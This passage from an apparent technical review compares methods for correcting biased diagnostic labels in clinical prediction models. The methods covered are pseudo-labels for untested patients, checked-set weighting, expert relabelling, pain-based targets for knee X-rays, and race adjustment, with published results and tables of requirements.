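When labels come from a test, the developer knows more than in the cases above because the records show who was tested. Training only on tested patients avoids the false "no disease" labels given to untested patients, but may discard most of the data.

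In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) use data from both tested and untested patients. Their method is a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing values and refitting a model to them.

1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested, t, from the patient's features and group.
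3. Give each tested patient the test result as a label, and each untested patient the disease model's current risk estimate, q.
4. Retrain the disease model on these labels, with an added penalty that depends on t.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

For an untested patient with a new prediction p, the penalty in step 4 is −q × log(1 − p × t). It lowers predictions most for patients whom clinicians would usually test. If q is 20%, the best new prediction for that patient alone is 17% when t, the chance of a test, is 90%, and 19.7% when t is 10%. Patients from an undertested group therefore move up in the ranking relative to the others. The aim is a fairer ranking, so the scores need not be accurate estimates of risk.

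The method assumes that the test is always right, that patients with the same features have the same risk of disease whatever their group, and that the recorded features and group account for any link between testing and disease. The last assumption fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill in a way that nobody records. The method also learns nothing about patients whom clinicians never test, because the penalty is zero when t is zero.

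Chang and Wiens first tried the method on simulated patients. In the main setting, clinicians tested a quarter of patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other although disease was half as common in that group. Across simulations with different rules for who was sick, the method's median AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model trained with untested patients labelled healthy and 0.815 for one trained only on tested patients. The tested-only model was less dependable, with an AUROC that fell to 0.623 under the least favourable rule, while the new method's never fell below 0.768.

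They measured fairness by the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area is zero if the curves coincide. The new method's median area was 0.030, slightly better than the 0.034 for SELF, a filtering method with an AUROC of only 0.677. The new method's advantage depended on how many patients clinicians tested. When they tested very few, every method left large gaps, and when they tested most, the tested-only model was good enough.

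The second test used the records of 5,301 Black and White intensive-care patients, with sepsis as the label. About 90% had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct. They then simulated testing bias by hiding some of the results according to invented rules.

In the main comparison, the method's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. The next best method reached 0.593. Group-weighted peer loss had a smaller gap between groups (0.070, compared with 0.105), but its AUROC varied almost three times as much between testing rules. Peer loss assumes that errors are random within each group, and the testing rules broke that assumption, which may explain the variation. An AUROC of 0.62 is low for any clinical use, and even the model trained on all the diagnoses did little better, so the methods might rank differently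 on an easier task.

### Requirements of each method

| Method | What the developer must know | What must be true of the labels or patients | Label errors in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing scores by 1 − ρ | Each group's miss rate | Random misses within each group, no false diagnoses | Simulated |
| Corrected loss | Both error rates in each group | Random errors within each group | Injected |
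| Group-weighted peer loss | 1 − ρ − φ for each group, and usually true prevalence | Random errors within each group | Injected, in both directions |
| Equal-sensitivity constraint | Each patient's group | Random misses in one group, equal prevalence, equally predictable disease | None (mathematical proof) |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | A fairness condition that the true labels meet | Labels as close to the truth as their bias allows | Injected, in images of digits |
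| Discarding suspicious records | No error rates | Wrong labels that stand out from the pattern in the data | Invented example |
| Chang and Wiens's method | Who was tested | Accurate tests, and recorded features and group that explain any link between testing and disease | Simulated testing, including on real sepsis records |

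## Using checked records or a better label

The corrections described so far use the recorded labels and an assumption about the errors in them. Developers can also bring in new information, either by asking experts to verify some or all of the labels or by training the model to predict something that clinicians' mistakes affect less.

### Learning the error pattern from a checked set

Tjandra and Wiens start from a common situation in hospitals, where codes or software have labelled a large dataset and a clinician then reads the charts of a small random sample to see how often the labels are right. For the patients in this sample, the developer knows both the recorded label and the true disease status. The sample has to include some wrong labels for the developer to learn the error pattern.

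The method trains two neural networks. The first predicts disease from the patient's features. The second receives the features and the recorded label, and estimates the probability that the label is correct, written β. A "no disease" label might get a β of 0.99 for a patient without symptoms and 0.6 for one with jaw ache and nausea. Because β can differ between patients in the same group, the method can handle instance-dependent noise. Training has four steps:

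1. Train both networks on the checked set alone.
2. Hold the second network fixed and train the first on all the records, counting each unchecked record in proportion to its β.
3. Hold the first network fixed and train the second, which learns to give a high β where the first network's prediction agrees with the label and a low β where it does not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until results on a held-back part of the checked set stop improving.

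The checked records stay in the loss throughout. Without them, the second network could do well in step 3 by marking every label as wrong. The hospital uses only the first network on new patients, who have no recorded label yet.

Weighting by β alone would make a group with many doubtful labels count for less, much as discarding suspicious records does. The method therefore divides by the share of the group's labels that seem correct. If r̂(g) is the estimated share of wrong labels in group g, then

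weight of a record = β / (1 − r̂(g)).

If 40% of one group's labels and 20% of another's seem wrong and are removed, multiplying the weights of the remaining records by 1.67 and 1.25 restores each group's full weight in training.

This factor restores the size of the group but not the share of it that is sick, because it multiplies the sick and healthy counts equally. Among 1,000 women with a true risk of 10% and a miss rate of 30%, the records would list 70 as sick and 930 as healthy, 30 of them wrongly. Even if β is perfectly accurate, the weights only reduce the 930 to the equivalent of 900. The model then learns a risk of 70 / 970, or 7.2%, compared with 7.0% if every label were used as recorded.

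Tjandra and Wiens prove that the weighted loss matches the loss on true labels, but their proof replaces each label's β with the group's average. That step fails when only sick patients are mislabelled, as in underdiagnosis, so most of the correction would have to come from the checked records themselves.

### Results with injected errors

The paper opens with the example of heart disease in women, but its clinical experiments compare White and non-White patients in intensive care. The models predicted respiratory failure (15,873 stays) and shock (19,342 stays). The researchers treated the recorded labels as correct, then reversed 20% of them in White patients and 40% in non-White patients, using a random combination of the patients' features to choose whom to mislabel.

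Each method's score is the harmonic mean of two measures, so it stays low if either is poor. The first is AUROC, and the second is one minus the average gap between the groups in sensitivity and false positive rate over all cut-offs. For respiratory failure, the proposed method scored 0.84 and the next best 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each. All the methods, including group-weighted peer loss, received the correct labels for the checked set, so the proposed method's advantage came from how it used them.

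The checked set for respiratory failure was 2% of the training data, or about 250 stays. Only about 11 of those patients would have had respiratory failure, and the researchers kept half of the set for tuning. Across their datasets, the method's performance fell noticeably when the checked set was 3% of the training data or less. It still did better than the other methods at these sizes, but one of them matched it when more than 5% of the data was checked. Performance also fell when one group dominated the checked set, but it held up as long as the smaller group made up between 20% and 80% of the set.

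The researchers varied the error rate in simulated data. Most methods performed about equally well until 40% of the smaller group's labels were wrong. Beyond that, the new method performed best until the rate reached 80%. These rates are shares of all the group's labels, not miss rates. In the illustrative population, only 3% of women's labels are wrong, so the experiments show little benefit at the error rates that underdiagnosis usually produces.

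The injected errors were also mostly the wrong kind for studying underdiagnosis. Fewer than 5% of the patients had respiratory failure, so roughly 95% of the reversed labels would have recorded patients without the condition as having it. The experiment resembles widespread overdiagnosis of non-White patients more than missed disease.

In a test of the method's parts, training on the checked records alone gave the worst results, and adding the unchecked records helped. The largest improvements came from continuing to train on the checked records alongside the unchecked ones, which suggests that much of the method's benefit depends on the checked records.

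A small checked set would contain few examples of missed diagnoses. If experts checked 3% of the illustrative population, they would review 300 women and 300 men. They would find missed disease in about nine women and one or two men, and the second network would have to learn from these few cases which "no disease" labels are likely to be wrong.

### Choosing cut-offs on checked records

A simpler use of a checked set is to move the model's cut-off. This is enough when clinicians miss cases at random within a group, because the model still ranks that group's patients correctly. In the mammography experiment from *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, correct validation labels protected the largest group but hardly helped the two small ones, because all the groups shared one cut-off. A separate cut-off for each group should fix that, though the experiment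 did not test this.

The number of checked records needed depends on whether the developer wants to control the false positive rate or the sensitivity. A cut-off chosen using 500 checked healthy women to give a 10% false positive rate would come within about 3 percentage points of that target, while one chosen using 50 checked sick women to give 80% sensitivity would come only within about 11. Changing the cut-off cannot correct the model's ranking of patients if clinicians mostly miss those with unusual symptoms.

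### Relabelling by experts

Experts can also review every patient who might have been missed. Taggart, Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Application of the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction in Clinical Practice*, compared such reviews with hospital diagnosis codes. Their data came from a hospital in Stockholm and from patients in the Scottish troponin trial whose doctors saw the newer test's results. The table shows how many of the type 1 heart attacks the experts identified had no heart attack code.

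| | Women without a code | Men without a code |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 336 of 1,245 (27%) | 345 of 1,942 (18%) |
| Stockholm | 54 of 352 (15%) | 87 of 759 (11%) |

These are miss rates for the kind of label that developers use, and they show that a better blood test alone did not make the records complete. The Stockholm gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the experts there used the same troponin limit for both sexes, so they may have overlooked some women.

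In Scotland, the difference between the sexes disappeared after adjustment for age, other illnesses and clinical features such as peak troponin. The median peak was 84 nanograms per litre in patients without a code and 1,928 in those with one. The labels are still wrong more often for women, but the adjustment suggests that the errors are instance-dependent. Dividing every woman's score by 0.73 would therefore overcorrect the obvious heart attacks and undercorrect the subtle ones.

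The gap between women and men also depends on which types of heart attack are counted. Clinicians rarely coded type 2 heart attacks in either sex (83% of women's and 82% of men's had no code). Type 2 made up a larger share of women's heart attacks, so counting both types together raises the miss rates to 40% for women and 27% for men.

Reviews like these take a lot of clinicians' time, because two usually read each record and a third settles disagreements. If each reading took ten minutes, reading 10,000 patients' records twice would take more than 3,300 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. The Scottish researchers limited the work by reviewing only patients with raised troponin.

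Experts also disagree. In *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I and Clinical Risk Scores*, two cardiologists agreed on type 1 heart attacks with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Independent Predictors of Repeat Emergency Room Presentations* reports that two clinicians agreed in 85% of cases for patients who returned to hospital with raised biomarkers, but the kappa was 0.58.

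Mistakes by reviewers matter most among people recorded as healthy, because this group is so large. Suppose experts reread the records of the 9,300 women without a diagnosis in the illustrative population, recognise 90% of the missed cases and wrongly diagnose 1% of the healthy women. They would add 270 correct diagnoses and 90 false ones.

AI may reduce the work of checking records. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (October 2026) used AI agents to answer questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The experts who set the reference standard directly agreed on only 65.2% of 500 answers. Most of the disagreements were trivial, and 8.4% of those that went to a further reviewer were clinically significant. A system that matches experts at reading records could check far more patients' records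 than a panel can, but it would still depend on what clinicians wrote down.

### What a chart review cannot find

In *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026) examined 619,599 emergency visits and found that ICD codes captured 94.4% of cases of acute coronary syndrome. They concluded that the codes are suitable for training screening models. However, their reference standard was the treating team's documented diagnosis. If the team mistook a woman's heart attack for indigestion, the code and the chart review would both be negative, and the comparison would count the label as correct.

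The 94.4% therefore measures how faithfully coders copied diagnoses. Coders had left out the diagnosis in 86% of the 257 cases without a code. The study also found 1,647 visits with a code but no documented diagnosis, usually because doctors had suspected the condition and later ruled it out. More than a quarter of the coded cases were false, yet several correction methods assume that records never list a healthy person as sick.

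Independent experts can overrule the treating team, but they still need evidence, and a chart without a troponin result or a scan may contain no evidence of the disease. *AI-guided refinement of coronary revascularization need in patients* describes models that predict who needs a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Not every patient had angiography, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out missed cases. To find such cases, a hospital would have to test some patients whom clinicians would not normally test, or follow them until the disease becomes apparent.

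### Cardiac models trained on experts' diagnoses

Some developers already train on expert-reviewed labels. Doudesis and colleagues, for example, trained the heart attack model CoDE-ACS on labels from two clinicians who reviewed each patient independently.

*Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* (Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach with 8,763 patients, about a third of them women. Two cardiologists reviewed each patient, and in the larger of the two source studies they agreed on 82.2% of diagnoses. The model version using two troponin measurements had an AUROC of 0.96, both on held-out patients and at a separate German hospital. It overestimated risk at the German hospital, so its scores still needed recalibrating despite the good labels.

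The main labels used one troponin limit for women and men. When the cardiologists' diagnoses were redone with separate limits, the model performed about as well as before. This result measures overall performance in a group that was mostly men, so it does not show how many of the newly diagnosed women the model found.

Champetier and colleagues name two further weaknesses. The treating doctor decided who had heart imaging, so the cardiologists had less information about some patients. As with CoDE-ACS, troponin was both an input to the model and part of the evidence for the labels, which may inflate its importance in the model.

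### Predicting patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

A developer who distrusts clinicians' judgements can train a model on a different label. The corrected care-management algorithm used a better measure of illness in place of costs. A study of knee osteoarthritis used the patient's own report of pain instead of the doctor's reading of an X-ray.

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4, on a scale developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either their pain has more causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade does not measure something inside the knee that causes pain.

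The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 people to predict a pain score from 0 to 100, and tested it on 1,295 other people. They measured how much of the pain difference between groups remained among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and among patients with the same score from the network.

| Difference in average pain (points) | Unadjusted | Same radiologist's grade | Same network score |
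|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial difference and the network's score for 43%. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful disease that the standard grade leaves out, and these signs are more common in Black patients. A model trained to reproduce the grade would have left them out too.

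A network can often recognise race from an X-ray, so it might have predicted more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong with their knees. But the score also predicted pain within racial groups, and did so better than the grade. Stronger evidence comes from a network trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned that they report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times as much. The increase could come from signs that are more common in Black patients' knees, from recognising race, or from both.

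If surgeons considered patients with severe pain and a severe score, rather than a severe grade, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether those additional patients would benefit from surgery. The researchers could not identify which features the network used. Its score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

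Pain is a good target for knee models because relieving it is a main purpose of treatment. Heart disease has no equally convenient substitute label. A patient can have a heart attack without chest pain, and chest pain often has another cause. Death is harder to mislabel, but predicting death is a different task from diagnosing a blocked artery.

### Adding race to the inputs

Sometimes a model's input, rather than its label, is poorly recorded. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) argues that the model may then need the patient's race as an input too. Its example is family history of colorectal cancer. Among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants reported a family history, although the cancer was slightly more common among Black participants.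 Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history.

A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% in White participants and not at all in Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. It therefore treats "no known family history" as stronger evidence of low risk than it is for Black patients, and in this study it underestimated their risk. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history differ by race, made the scores better calibrated in both groups. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half, up from 66.1%.

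Most of that shift probably did not come from reinterpreting family history, because about 94% of Black participants had no known family history, and the new model also gave them 38% higher odds than White participants without one. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including access to screening. Ranking hardly improved, with AUROC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

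Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that race adjustment can direct attention and resources towards White patients. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a widely used formula raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. That formula assumed a biological difference in muscle mass, whereas Zink and colleagues estimated the effect of race from data on which patients developed cancer. This difference answers part of the objection to race adjustment, but only if cancers were recorded equally well in both groups.

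When labels are biased, giving a model patients' race or sex can worsen underdiagnosis, which is the opposite of what Zink and colleagues want. In the illustrative population, adding sex reduces the number of sick women flagged from 654 to 571 per 1,000, because the model learns that women receive fewer diagnoses. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that race adjustment may not help when a model predicts a biased label, and their results held when they defined the cancer outcome in other ways. Developers should therefore check the labels before deciding whether to include race or sex.

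### Needs and remaining errors

Even with better labels, a gap between groups may remain because of other causes. In the breast MRI study, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, about 60% of the gap between younger and older patients remained without the biased training labels. The table lists what each remedy requires and which label errors or other problems it leaves unsolved.

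| Remedy | What the developer needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting labels with a checked set | A representative sample with enough missed cases from each group | Low scores for underdiagnosed groups, unless the checked records correct them |
| Separate cut-offs chosen on checked records | Checked patients in each group | Wrong rankings when misses depend on symptoms |
| Relabelling by experts | At least two reviewers per record, and test results for them to review | Disease that nobody tested for, and errors that experts share |
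| Predicting a different outcome | An outcome that matters to patients and does not depend on the doubtful diagnosis | Any mismatch between that outcome and the disease |
| Adding race or sex to the inputs | Labels that are equally accurate in every group | All label bias, which the model may reproduce more closely |
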